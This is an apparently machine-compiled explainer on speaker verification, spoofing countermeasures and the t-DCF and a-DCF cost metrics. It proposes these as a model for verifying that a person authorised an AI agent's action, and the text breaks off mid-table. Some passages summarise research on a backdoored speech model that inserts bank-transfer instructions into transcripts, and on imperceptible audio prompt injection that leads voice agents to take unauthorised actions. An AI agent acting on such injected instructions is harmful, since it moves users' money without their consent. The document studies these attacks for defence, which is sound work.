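# Speaker verification metrics as a model for checking who authorised an AI agent's action

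## Speaker verification, spoofing and the actions of AI agents

Automatic speaker verification (ASV) compares a voice sample with an enrolled voice to accept or reject a claimed identity. Many call centres use it to check callers. Recordings and synthetic speech can fool it, so engineers pair it with a countermeasure (CM), a detector that separates genuine human speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech. Since 2018, speech researchers have had methods for scoring the two checks together. Those methods may also help with the newer problem of establishing that a person really wanted an action, such as spending money or deleting files, that software takes on their behalf.

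A voice assistant with access to its owner's bank account might receive the instruction "send the payment". The instruction could come from the owner, from a visitor who is perhaps talking about something else, or from a loudspeaker playing a clone of the owner's voice. It could also be part of a voicemail or an invoice that the owner asked the assistant to summarise. The assistant should send the money only if the owner asked it to.

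Banks already offer assistants that take payment instructions by voice. Since September 2026, customers of Zopa, a British digital bank, can send money to friends and settle invoices by voice, according to Tech.eu's *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (2026). Zopa's suggested requests include "Move £50 to my holiday pot". India's state-owned Bank of Baroda launched an app the same month that lets users start and complete payments by speaking, according to The Pioneer's *BoB's new mobile app to help customers make payments using voice commands* (2026). However, an assistant can take a voice command without checking whose voice it is. The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026) reports that the British bank's assistant organises bill payments from a voice or text prompt. Starling Bank notes that the voice prompts come through the phone's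 own keyboard, so the assistant probably receives text and has no voice to compare.

Other banks are stricter. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in a single week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside AI agents cannot move customers' money, though authorised connectors may still read balances.

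### How a voice check works

A person enrols by supplying a speech sample, which the system stores, usually as a statistical model of the voice. Later, somebody claims to be that person and supplies a test sample. The two samples make up one trial. The system gives the pair a numerical score, and a higher score means stronger evidence that one person produced both samples. The score is often a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the samples are if they share a speaker than if they do not. The system accepts the claim only if the score is above a threshold.

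*Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) sorts attempts to pass speaker verification into three classes. In a target trial, the true speaker makes the attempt. In a non-target trial, another person makes it without trying to deceive. In a spoof trial, an attacker uses faked speech. The system should accept only target trials.

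A miss is the rejection of an attempt that the system should have accepted, and a false alarm is the acceptance of one that it should have rejected. For a verifier with threshold τ, evaluators estimate both rates by counting:

- miss rate at τ = target trials scoring τ or less ÷ all target trials
- false alarm rate at τ = non-target trials scoring above τ ÷ all non-target trials

Raising the threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. If a test contains 1,000 target trials and 10,000 non-target trials, and at some threshold the verifier rejects 30 of the targets and accepts 300 of the non-targets, both rates are 3%, so the EER is 3%. In a finite test the rates seldom match exactly, so evaluators interpolate to estimate the EER.

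The EER has an obvious appeal. It compresses a whole trade-off into one figure, and nobody has to say in advance how bad each error is or how often impostors will turn up. But few organisations would run a system at that threshold. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for people logging in to government services, show how lopsided a practical setting can be. They require a biometric system to accept no more than one casual impostor in 10,000, and they recommend that it reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. The tolerated error rates differ by a factor of 500, because a rejected user can usually just try again. (Voice gets no benefit from this allowance: NIST forbids voice comparison for the purpose altogether.)

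### What a countermeasure adds

Engineers build a speaker verifier to tell one speaker from another, so it has little or no means of rejecting a good copy of the right speaker. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, work through the worst case, in which faked speech gets the same scores as the owner's real speech. A verifier that wrongly rejects its owner only 1% of the time then accepts 99% of the fakes, and making it better at recognising its owner makes it accept more of them.

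In February 2023 a Vice journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a free AI-generated recording of his voice (IAPP, *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording*, 2023). Todisco (2026), in *Trustworthy voice biometrics in the age of generative AI*, observes that current cloning systems need only limited data to produce natural speech that stays consistent with a given speaker.

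The countermeasure uses only the test sample, a general model of human speech and a general model of faked speech, so it needs no enrolled voice for each customer. It produces its own score, with its own threshold, for how likely the sample is to be human. The score doesn't depend on who is speaking, so even a perfect countermeasure would accept the visitor in the kitchen, who is a real human being. Speaker verification is therefore needed to reject other people's real voices, and the countermeasure is needed to reject faked speech that speaker verification might accept.

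The usual arrangement is a tandem, in which the countermeasure passes to the verifier only the speech it classifies as human. Engineers can also put the verifier first or run the two in parallel. In all three arrangements, the claim succeeds only if both detectors accept it, and the customer sees a single system that accepts or rejects the claim. Errors by either detector affect the customer, since a countermeasure that mistakes a hoarse voice for a synthetic one can lock out the owner, as a bad verifier can.

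People who build attack detectors often use "false alarm" for a harmless request that the detector stops. The term means nearly the opposite in speaker verification, so it is clearer to call such a request "wrongly blocked".

### Attacks before and after the microphone

An attacker can play faked speech to a microphone or insert it into the system after the microphone. ASVspoof, a community-run series of challenges on detecting faked speech, calls the first a physical attack and the second a logical attack. The distinction matters most where the defender does not own the microphone. *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a call centre whose customers ring from their own phones. An attacker can run a voice modification system between the microphone and the call centre, without playing the fake through a loudspeaker. For such attacks, NIST recommends checking the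 integrity of the sensor and the device around it, as well as examining the sample.

A spoken request to an AI agent has to be turned into text and then into a decision, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack on the first of these steps. The researchers trained speech models to add a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript when one particular person speaks, and rarely for anybody else. When they gave the transcripts to ordinary agents with access to tools, all four agents tested made harmful transfers. The attacker needs no access to the victim's audio at the time, but somebody must have tampered with the speech model beforehand, which is a demanding condition. If that condition is met, a speaker verifier and a countermeasure examining the audio would both be right to accept it, because the victim really is speaking and the instruction is added only during transcription.

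### From separate tests to joint tests

Organised work on detecting faked speech for speaker verification began in 2013 and led to the first ASVspoof challenge in 2015. That edition covered synthetic and converted speech, and its evaluation set held 9,404 genuine and 184,000 faked samples from ten kinds of attack, five of which were absent from the training data. The 2017 edition covered replayed recordings, with 1,298 genuine and 12,008 faked samples from 161 replay sessions. In both editions, participants submitted countermeasure scores, which the organisers ranked by EER without using a speaker verifier.

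This was sensible because the organisers wanted to build a field quickly, and a team could enter without knowing anything about speaker recognition. Almost 50 participants submitted results in 2017. But nobody deploys a countermeasure by itself, and its EER does not reliably predict how well the combined system will work.

In 2018 Kinnunen and colleagues paired each of the ten best entries from each challenge with the same speaker verifier. They computed the expected cost of each pair's combined errors, a measure they named the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), assuming that attacks made up 0.1%, 1% or 5% of all attempts. Among the 2015 entries, system A had the lowest EER, 1.57% against 2.55% for system B, but B gave the lower joint cost at all three attack rates. At 5%, the joint cost was 0.1684 with B, 0.1735 with A and 0.4061 for the verifier alone. Among the 2017 entries, the one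 with the lowest EER also had the lowest joint cost. The entry with the highest EER of the ten (21.17%) had a lower joint cost than the entry with the second-lowest EER (12.41%) when attacks were rare, but a higher one when they made up 5% of attempts.

Reversals like these happen because the EER compares detectors at the threshold where each rejects real people as often as it accepts fakes. A bank whose callers are nearly all genuine would choose a threshold that rejects far fewer real people, and a different detector may do best there. Kinnunen and colleagues add that some fakes matter more than others. If a fake sounds human but not much like the account holder, a countermeasure that accepts it does little harm, because a good verifier will reject it.

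The choice of countermeasure sometimes hardly mattered. On the 2015 data, with attacks at 0.1% of attempts, all ten entries had joint costs between 0.1661 and 0.1670, and a perfect countermeasure would have reached 0.1660. The finding supports the modest claim, which Kinnunen and colleagues repeated in 2023, that the detector which looks best alone "does not always offer the best protection" to the verifier behind it. The finding led ASVspoof to make the joint cost its main measure for the next two editions.

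### Agents, principals and injected instructions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues complex goals for a user with limited direct supervision, often by operating other software. The person on whose authority it acts is its principal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday by searching the web, looking up flights and messaging an airline. A mistake in looking up flights harms nobody, but buying a ticket is a consequential action, meaning one that is expensive or hard to undo. Deleting a folder and disclosing a medical record are also consequential actions.

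In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that an AI system processes, and the system follows them. The material can be a web page, an email or audio. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, point out that when a model takes in speech directly, the same audio can be both material to analyse and a command to obey. In their scenario, a user asks an assistant to transcribe a meeting recording that an attacker has altered, and the alteration sounds like ordinary reverberation to a listener. The attacker neither sees nor changes the user's request. With such recordings, the researchers led commercial voice agents to take actions that the users had not authorised. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) concerns a live version of the attack, in which the attacker's signal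 plays over the user's speech and passes for background noise.

Set beside the three trial types, the possible origins of "send the payment" look like this:

| Origin of the instruction | Type of trial | Check that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner says it | Target | None; the payment should go through |
| A visitor says it | Non-target | Speaker verifier |
| A loudspeaker plays a clone or recording of the owner | Spoof | Countermeasure |
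| A file that the owner asked the agent to process contains it | None of the three | Neither voice check |
| A compromised speech model adds it to the owner's words | Target, judged by the audio | Neither voice check |

The analogy between voice authentication and agent security fits less well in the bottom two rows. In both, the owner is present and the voice is real, but the owner did not authorise the payment.

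### Authentication, delegation and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Delegation sets what an agent may do in general, such as buying tickets on two named sites up to a spending limit. South and colleagues propose signed credentials that would let an outside service verify such a delegation. Authorisation, as used here, is narrower and covers a single action, such as the principal approving a payment of a specific amount to a specific payee. South and colleagues use "authorization" more broadly, for the whole range of things an identified party may do.

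An agent's action can pass all the general checks even though nobody approved that particular action. For example, an owner who has allowed an agent to pay bills of up to £500 is correctly recognised by voice and asks it to summarise the morning's post. One letter contains an instruction to pay £400 to a stranger, and the agent pays. Authentication worked and the payment was within the delegated limit, but nobody authorised it. One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval before any risky step. South and colleagues favour combining this with fixed rules, and warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

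How to tell whether a safeguard of this kind works is still an open question. Speech researchers can measure how well two imperfect checks together admit the right person and keep out impostors and fakes. A similar measure might show how well a safeguard admits a principal's real instructions and keeps out cloned voices and injected instructions. This is plausible because Kinnunen and colleagues present their 2023 method as suitable for any two yes-or-no detectors in sequence, in biometrics or elsewhere. No published metric appears to apply this approach to the authorisation of agents' actions.

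There are three main ways to judge such a safeguard. An evaluator can score it like a speaker verification trial, using labelled attempts of each type and a stated penalty for each error. A designer can tie the principal's approval to one exact action, so that approving one payment cannot release another, and judge the safeguard by whether it enforces that limit. A tester can attack the whole agent and count how often the attacker gets the money, regardless of which check was supposed to prevent it.

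## The tandem detection cost function

The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) is the average cost, per attempt, of the errors that a countermeasure and a speaker verifier make together. An evaluator lists the errors the pair can make, estimates how likely each one is, and weights it by its assigned cost and by how often that kind of attempt is assumed to occur. NIST has used a cost function of this kind, but without faked speech, in its speaker recognition evaluations since 1996. Kinnunen and colleagues extended it to spoofing in 2018, then reduced the number of parameters and worked out the special case of a verifier that nobody can adjust in 2020.

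### Four ways to go wrong

The usual tandem runs the countermeasure first and passes only the speech it accepts to the verifier. This leaves three possible decisions: the countermeasure rejects, the verifier rejects, or both accept.

Three decisions and three kinds of attempt (target, non-target and spoof) make nine combinations, and five of them are correct. In two of the correct ones, the detector that rejects the attempt is not the one meant to catch it. The countermeasure may reject a non-target speaker whose voice is real, or the verifier may reject a spoof that got past the countermeasure. The function assigns no cost to either outcome, because the system as a whole was right to reject the attempt.

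The other four combinations are errors. Their probabilities depend on five error rates, which evaluators estimate by counting:

- Pmiss(CM): the share of human speech that the countermeasure rejects
- Pfa(CM): the share of fakes that the countermeasure accepts
- Pmiss(ASV): the share of target trials that the verifier rejects
- Pfa(ASV): the share of non-target trials that the verifier accepts
- Pspoof(ASV): the share of fakes that the verifier accepts when no countermeasure protects it

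| Error | Attempt | Countermeasure | Verifier | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Target | Accepts | Rejects | (1 − Pmiss(CM)) × Pmiss(ASV) |
| b | Non-target | Accepts | Accepts | (1 − Pmiss(CM)) × Pfa(ASV) |
| c | Spoof | Accepts | Accepts | Pfa(CM) × Pspoof(ASV) |
| d | Target | Rejects | Does not run | Pmiss(CM) |

Each probability is for one kind of attempt only. Error c, for example, is the chance that a given fake gets through. Multiplying the rates assumes that the two detectors err independently.

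### Costs and asserted priors

The evaluator next sets three costs. Cmiss is the cost of rejecting the true speaker, Cfa is the cost of accepting another person, and Cspoof is the cost of accepting a fake. The 2018 version assigned separate costs to the countermeasure's errors and the verifier's. The 2020 version assigns costs to the errors of the whole system, because a customer who cannot reach her account is affected the same way whichever detector rejected her.

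The evaluator also states how common each kind of attempt will be in use, through the asserted priors πtar, πnon and πspoof, which add up to 1. A serious error that almost never happens can matter less than a minor one that happens often.

Multiplying prior, price and probability for each error, and adding up, gives the full formula:

t-DCF = Cmiss × πtar × [(1 − Pmiss(CM)) × Pmiss(ASV) + Pmiss(CM)]
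 + Cfa × πnon × (1 − Pmiss(CM)) × Pfa(ASV)
 + Cspoof × πspoof × Pfa(CM) × Pspoof(ASV)

The three lines are the losses from rejecting owners, accepting strangers and accepting fakes. With no countermeasure and a spoof prior of zero, the formula reduces to NIST's older cost function.

The priors need not match the make-up of the test set. In the synthetic and converted speech part of ASVspoof 2019, 63,882 of the 102,579 trials (62%) were spoofs, but the organisers set the spoof prior at 5%. This works because each error rate is calculated within a single class, so adding spoofs to the test makes the estimate more precise without changing the spoof prior in the formula.

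The 5% is an assumption, because nobody knows how often attackers try to fool voice checks. Kinnunen and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that anyone who could detect and count the attacks would hardly need research on spoofing. They described a hypothetical bank in which 99% of human attempts come from the account holder and accepting either kind of impostor costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer. They called the numbers arbitrary but reasonable.

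Later work still uses these numbers. With a spoof prior of 0.05, the 99:1 split gives a target prior of 0.9405 and a non-target prior of 0.0095. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) set those priors and the tenfold cost for the fifth challenge, where the t-DCF became a secondary measure behind the a-DCF, a cost for systems that output a single score. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) uses the same three priors. Sharing them makes results comparable across papers, but they are still assumptions about a hypothetical bank, and an operator with different customers should replace them.

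### A worked example

The error rates in this example are invented. The costs are 1 for a miss and 10 for either kind of false alarm, and the priors are 0.9405 for targets, 0.0095 for non-targets and 0.05 for spoofs. The verifier rejects 2% of targets, and accepts 2% of non-targets and 60% of spoofs. The countermeasure rejects 3% of human speech and accepts 5% of spoofs.

The owner gets past the countermeasure 97% of the time, and the verifier then rejects 2% of those attempts, so error a has a probability of 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.0194. Error b has the same probability, because the verifier's two error rates happen to be equal. A fake passes both checks with probability 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, and error d is the countermeasure's miss rate, 0.03. The costs are then:

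- rejected owners: 1 × 0.9405 × (0.0194 + 0.03) = 0.0465
- accepted strangers: 10 × 0.0095 × 0.0194 = 0.0018
- accepted fakes: 10 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0150

The total is about 0.063, where rejecting one owner counts as 1. This is about the same loss as rejecting 6.3 owners in every 100 attempts and making no other mistakes.

Without the countermeasure, the verifier rejects fewer owners, and those rejections add 0.0188 to the cost. But it accepts 60% of the fakes, which adds 10 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.3. Accepted strangers add 0.0019. The total is about 0.321, five times the cost with the countermeasure.

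A raw cost is hard to judge because it depends on the penalty assigned to each error. Evaluators therefore divide it by the cost of a system that ignores its input, which Kinnunen and colleagues compare to a door lock that opens with any key or with none. Accepting everyone costs 10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.595, and rejecting everyone costs 1 × 0.9405, so the divisor is the smaller figure, 0.595. The normalised cost is then 0.106 with the countermeasure and 0.539 without it. A value of 1 would mean that the bank could do as well by accepting everyone.

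### When the verifier is fixed

People who build countermeasures often have no control over the verifier. In ASVspoof 2019, for instance, entrants submitted only countermeasure scores and the organisers supplied the verifier. Its three error rates are then constants, and the formula collapses to

t-DCF = C0 + C1 × Pmiss(CM) + C2 × Pfa(CM)

where

- C0 = πtar × Cmiss × Pmiss(ASV) + πnon × Cfa × Pfa(ASV)
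- C1 = πtar × Cmiss − C0
- C2 = πspoof × Cspoof × Pspoof(ASV)

C0, known in the literature as the ASV floor, is the cost that would remain with a perfect countermeasure. It comes entirely from the verifier confusing one real person with another. In the example it is 0.0207.

C1 is the weight on human speech that the countermeasure rejects, 0.920 in the example. It is slightly lower than the full cost of rejecting every owner because the verifier would have rejected a few of those owners anyway, and because some of the rejected speech comes from strangers whom the verifier would have let in.

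C2 is the weight on fakes that the countermeasure accepts, 0.3 in the example. It grows with the verifier's weakness to fakes.

The formula gives 0.0207 + 0.920 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05, which is 0.063 again. C1 is about three times C2, so a developer should reject one more percentage point of human speech only if doing so stops at least three more percentage points of fakes.

If the verifier rejects everyone, the weights C1 and C2 are both zero, and the countermeasure has no effect. If the verifier accepts everyone, C2 reaches its maximum, and C1 becomes negative if strangers cost the bank more than rejected owners would. The countermeasure would then save money by rejecting human speech at random.

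The normalisation also changes, which can confuse readers of published results. Because only the countermeasure is under test, the raw cost is divided by the cost of a working verifier behind a useless countermeasure, which is C0 plus the smaller of C1 and C2. In the example this is 0.321, the cost of the verifier alone, so the verifier alone scores exactly 1. The full system's raw cost is unchanged, but its normalised score rises from 0.106 to 0.197.

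### When attacks are rare

Suppose that only one attempt in 1,000 is an attack. With the same 99:1 split between targets and non-targets, the priors become 0.98901, 0.00999 and 0.001. Nothing about the two detectors changes. Expected results per 100,000 attempts are:

| | 5% spoofs, verifier alone | 5% spoofs, with countermeasure | 0.1% spoofs, verifier alone | 0.1% spoofs, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
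| Owners rejected | 1,881 | 4,646 | 1,978 | 4,886 |
| Other people accepted | 19 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Fakes accepted | 3,000 | 150 | 60 | 3 |
| Average cost per attempt | 0.321 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.051 |

The countermeasure now raises the cost from about 0.028 to 0.051. It stops 57 more fakes, which removes 570 units of cost, but it also rejects about 2,900 more owners, each of whom adds one unit. With these error rates and cost weights, the countermeasure lowers the cost only when attacks exceed about 0.5% of attempts.

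Kinnunen and colleagues found something similar when they varied the spoof prior for a real system, T45, which came second on synthetic and converted speech in ASVspoof 2019. At a prior of 0.001, its normalised cost was only slightly below 1, because attacks were "simply too rare" for even a good countermeasure to make much difference. They add that a system whose operator expects no attacks should have no countermeasure.

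T45 stayed just below 1, whereas the invented countermeasure would score 1.84 on the same scale, because their thresholds were set differently. Kinnunen and colleagues set T45's threshold to its best position for each prior, and when attacks are rare, the countermeasure rejects almost nobody at that position. The example keeps the threshold fixed. An operator who expects fewer attacks than the designer did should therefore try loosening the countermeasure before removing it.

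The same arithmetic applies to any filter that inspects an AI agent's instructions before the agent acts. If real attacks are rare, most of the filter's cost will come from requests it wrongly blocks. But the result depends heavily on the costs assigned to each kind of error, and a fraudulent transfer may well cost more than ten repeated requests. In the example with one attack in 1,000, the countermeasure becomes worthwhile once accepting a fake costs about 51 times as much as rejecting an owner, which seems plausible for a large payment.

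### Minimum and actual cost

Every cost depends on the thresholds. The minimum cost is the lowest that any threshold could have achieved on the test data, and the evaluator finds it by trying them all using the correct answers. The actual cost is the cost at a threshold that the system's developers chose beforehand. Operators incur the actual cost, but most published t-DCF figures are minimums.

A normalised minimum cost can never exceed 1, because the search for the minimum includes the thresholds that accept or reject everything. A normalised actual cost can exceed 1, which means the system does worse than the baseline of simply accepting or rejecting everything, whichever has the lower cost.

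In 2020 Kinnunen and colleagues tried out a way of choosing both thresholds in advance. The verifier's developer picks the threshold that minimises C0 on development data and passes on the resulting error rates. The countermeasure's developer uses those rates to calculate C1 and C2, and then picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on the same data. The results for the two best entries in each part of ASVspoof 2019 were:

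| Entry | Attacks | Cost with the countermeasure's best threshold | Cost with both thresholds chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T05 | Synthetic and converted speech | 0.0367 | 0.3260 |
| T45 | Synthetic and converted speech | 0.0785 | 0.4989 |
| T28 | Simulated replay | 0.0715 | 0.0718 |
| T45 | Simulated replay | 0.0740 | 0.0769 |

Choosing in advance barely raised the cost on replayed speech. On synthetic and converted speech, it made T05's cost nearly nine times as high, probably because the attacks in the test set were much more varied than those in the development set. Even so, T05's cost of 0.3260 is about a third of the cost of having no countermeasure, so it would have been well worth installing.

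Wang and colleagues report larger gaps between minimum and actual cost from 2024, for countermeasures scored without a verifier. The cost was 1.90 × Pmiss(CM) + Pfa(CM). For the actual cost, the organisers set the threshold at −ln(1.90), about −0.64, which is correct if scores are true log-likelihood ratios. The leading entry among teams allowed to use outside data had a minimum cost of 0.0750 and an actual cost of 1.0000. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the threshold, so it accepted every fake. Fourteen of the 34 entries in that category had an actual cost of 1.0000.

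These are failures of calibration, the degree to which scores can be read as evidence of known strength. They are weak evidence of how well the systems separate real speech from fake, and rescaling the scores might fix many of them. The teams also had little reason to calibrate their scores, since the organisers only encouraged it and ranked entries by minimum cost. Better calibration was possible, as the third-placed entry had a minimum cost of 0.0937 and an actual cost of 0.1375.

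Calibrating a tandem is harder than calibrating a single detector, for which a formula gives the ideal threshold from the error costs and priors. In 2020 Kinnunen and colleagues had no such formula for a pair of detectors facing three kinds of attempt, and they left the problem open.

### Results from the challenges

Some of the reversals in the 2018 comparison were large. The ranks of four entries, each among the ten best of its year, follow from the costs that Kinnunen and colleagues published:

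| Entry | Rank by EER | Rank by t-DCF, 0.1% spoofs | Rank by t-DCF, 1% spoofs | Rank by t-DCF, 5% spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, A | 1 | 6 (tied) | 4 | 3 |
| 2015, B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2017, S02 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 2017, S06 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

S02 and S06 swap ranks between 1% and 5%. S06 evidently catches more fakes at thresholds that reject very few real people, and S02 does better once attacks are common enough to justify rejecting more real people.

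Some of the differences behind the ranks are small. At 0.1% spoofs on the 2017 data, the raw cost was 0.0307 with no countermeasure and 0.0228 with a perfect one. S06 reduced it to 0.0291 and S02 to 0.0305, so an operator could reasonably have decided to use neither. At 5% spoofs, the raw cost was 0.4169 with no countermeasure, 0.2429 with S06 and 0.1847 with S02, so the choice mattered a good deal.

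Two years later Kinnunen and colleagues rescored the ten best entries of each challenge with a newer verifier based on a neural network, using spoof priors of 1% and 5%. All the countermeasures lowered the cost, but none reduced it to the minimum set by the verifier's own errors. Normalised costs were higher at 1% than at 5% because the countermeasure rejects real people at the same rate however few attacks there are. Rank changes were again most noticeable for 2017, which Kinnunen and colleagues attributed to the teams having competed on EER.

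ASVspoof 2019 was the first challenge to rank its entries by t-DCF, and Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) published the full tables in *ASVspoof 2019*. Ranking by EER would have kept the first six entries on synthetic and converted speech, and the first nine on replayed speech, in the same order. The two rankings differed further down. On synthetic and converted speech, T39 came seventh with an EER of 7.42%, ahead of T32, even though T32 had a lower EER of 4.92%.

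The floor helps in deciding whether to work on the countermeasure or the verifier. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a normalised cost of 0.0692 for T05, the winning countermeasure for synthetic and converted speech, against 0.0627 for a perfect one. For replayed speech, the figures were 0.1437 and 0.1354. On those recordings, nearly all the remaining cost came from the verifier, so further work on the best countermeasures could gain very little.

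Scores for single attacks need careful reading. In 2019, a voice conversion attack labelled A17 was the hardest to detect and produced the highest normalised costs, yet it hardly ever fooled the verifier. Todisco and colleagues explain that A17's C2 is so small that rejecting human speech counts 26 times as much as accepting the fake. They conclude that A17 is a real problem in terms of the t-DCF.

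That conclusion needs a qualification, because the normalisation also depends on the attack. According to Nautsch and colleagues, even a perfect countermeasure would score 0.4218 on A17, and T05 scored 0.4418. The verifier's errors add about 0.026 to the cost before normalisation. Dividing that by the perfect countermeasure's score gives the raw cost of an unprotected verifier, which is about 0.06 if every attack were an A17 (0.026/0.4218) and about 0.41 for the full mix (0.026/0.0627). A17's high score thus means that countermeasures improve little on a verifier that already handled the attack fairly well, and a bank would lose far more to the other attacks if it left them unchecked.

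Two versions of the cost formula are still in use, and their values cannot be compared directly. The organisers' original formula for 2019 had no C0 term, so a perfect countermeasure scored 0. By that formula T05 scored 0.0069 and the runner-up 0.0510, about seven times as much. With C0 included, the scores are 0.0692 and 0.1104. Nautsch and colleagues say the change has a negligible effect on rankings. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) keeps the original formula so that its results remain comparable with earlier work on the 2019 data. The lowest cost it reports, 0.0416, looks better than T05's 0.0692 but is about six times T05's score of 0.0069 by the same formula.

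## Metrics for single-score systems and for unstated costs

The t-DCF can score only a system that keeps its two checks separate, each with its own threshold and error rates. Many newer systems instead add the two scores together, combine embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a recording), or train one network to do both checks. Such a system has one threshold and one score, for whether the test sample is both human and from the right person, so it has no separate countermeasure error rates to put into the formula. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, therefore call the t-DCF "unnecessarily restrictive" and propose a cost function for any system that can output a single score.

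### Three equal error rates

The first challenge for complete systems came before that proposal, and its organisers used equal error rates. Jung, Tak and colleagues (2022), in *SASV 2022*, report entries from 23 teams, tested on the synthetic and converted speech from ASVspoof 2019. SASV stands for spoofing-aware speaker verification. The organisers calculated three rates from each system's single score:

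- SV-EER compares target trials with non-target trials and leaves out spoofs.
- SPF-EER compares target trials with spoof trials and leaves out non-targets.
- SASV-EER compares target trials with non-targets and spoofs pooled together. It decided the ranking.

The SPF-EER resembles the countermeasure EER of the ASVspoof challenges but measures something different. The evaluation plan, *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022), explains that a standalone countermeasure examines one recording, whereas a system in this challenge compares a recording with an enrolled voice. Such a system can therefore lower its SPF-EER by rejecting fakes that don't sound like the enrolled speaker.

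A verifier with no countermeasure had an SASV-EER of 23.83%. The organisers' simplest baseline added the countermeasure's score to the verifier's and reached 19.31%. When they first mapped the countermeasure's score to the range from 0 to 1, the same addition gave 1.71%. The verifier's score already had a narrow range, so the raw countermeasure score had probably dominated the sum.

The winning entry reached 0.13%, far below the 1.63% that the baseline verifier scored on human speech alone. Jung and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of detector improve each other's performance. The comparison is loose because the winner, like the other two leading entries, was an ensemble of separate verifiers and countermeasures, so some of the gain may come from having more and better detectors.

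### How the test mix changes the SASV-EER

An ordinary EER doesn't depend on how many trials of each kind a test contains. The SASV-EER loses this property by pooling two classes. Suppose that a single-score system has these invented error rates at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Targets rejected | Non-targets accepted | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most lenient) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
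| 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| 4 (strictest) | 6.3% | 0.5% | 6.3% |

The SV-EER is 1.3%, at threshold 1, and the SPF-EER is 6.3%, at threshold 4. Suppose a test has 1,000 target trials and 10,000 trials that the system should reject.

If 9,000 of those 10,000 are non-targets and 1,000 are spoofs, the two error rates are equal at threshold 2. The system rejects 20 targets, which is 2%, and accepts 90 non-targets and 110 spoofs, a total of 200, or 2% of the 10,000, so the SASV-EER is 2%.

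If 1,000 are non-targets and 9,000 are spoofs, the rates are equal at threshold 3. The system rejects 60 targets and accepts 6 non-targets and 594 spoofs, so the SASV-EER is 6%, triple its earlier value for the same system.

The effect is just as large with real scores. In 2023 Kinnunen and colleagues took the baseline verifier from the 2022 challenge and varied the share of spoofs among the trials it should reject. Its EER was 1.63% with no spoofs, 12.47% when a fifth of those trials were spoofs, 20.85% when half were and 30.74% when all were. The challenge's figure of 23.83% comes from a test in which the share was about two-thirds.

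For this reason, Shim and colleagues "strongly discourage any further use" of the SASV-EER, and advise anyone who wants equal error rates to report the SV-EER and SPF-EER separately. In defence of the 2022 ranking, Jung and colleagues note that the best entries had similarly low values for both. The pooled rate always lies between the two, so the mix hardly matters when they are close, as they were for the winner (0.11% and 0.17%). But readers need to see both rates to know that they are close. The SASV-EER is still in use. *ELEAT-SAGA* (Asali, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) reports it beside the newer cost function, although Lapidot was among those who had advised against it.

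### The a-DCF

The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) uses the same costs and asserted priors as the t-DCF. The difference is that its three error rates belong to the whole system, at a single threshold τ:

a-DCF(τ) = Cmiss × πtar × Pmiss(τ)
 + Cfa × πnon × Pfa(τ)
 + Cspoof × πspoof × Pspoof(τ)

Here Pmiss is the share of targets that the system rejects, Pfa is the share of non-targets it accepts, and Pspoof is the share of spoofs it accepts. As with a complete tandem, evaluators normalise the result by dividing it by the smaller of Cmiss × πtar and (Cfa × πnon + Cspoof × πspoof).

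Shim and colleagues use two sets of parameters, with a cost of 1 for a miss and 10 for either kind of false alarm:

| Set | πtar | πnon | πspoof | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-DCF1 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| a-DCF2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

For the invented system at threshold 2, the first set gives 0.94 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.0748, or 0.125 after division by 0.6. That is the lowest cost of the four thresholds. With the second set, threshold 1 has the lowest cost, at 0.140. Both results are the same whether the test contains 1,000 spoofs or 9,000.

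A tandem can also have an a-DCF if its designer fixes the first detector's threshold in advance. Attempts that the first detector rejects get the lowest possible score, and the rest get the second detector's score. Shim and colleagues tried this with the verifier first. One pair of detectors had an a-DCF1 of 0.0222 when the verifier's threshold was strict, but 0.1551 when it was very lenient, with an SV-EER of 44.71%. The lenient verifier evidently let most strangers through, and the countermeasure did not separate them from the owner.

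### Two systems that change places

Shim and colleagues also scored several systems that consist of a single network. Two of them, labelled S1 and S2, show how much the priors matter:

| | SV-EER | SPF-EER | SASV-EER | a-DCF1 (5% spoofs) | a-DCF2 (1% spoofs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.82% | 0.58% | 1.19% | 0.0222 | 0.0578 |
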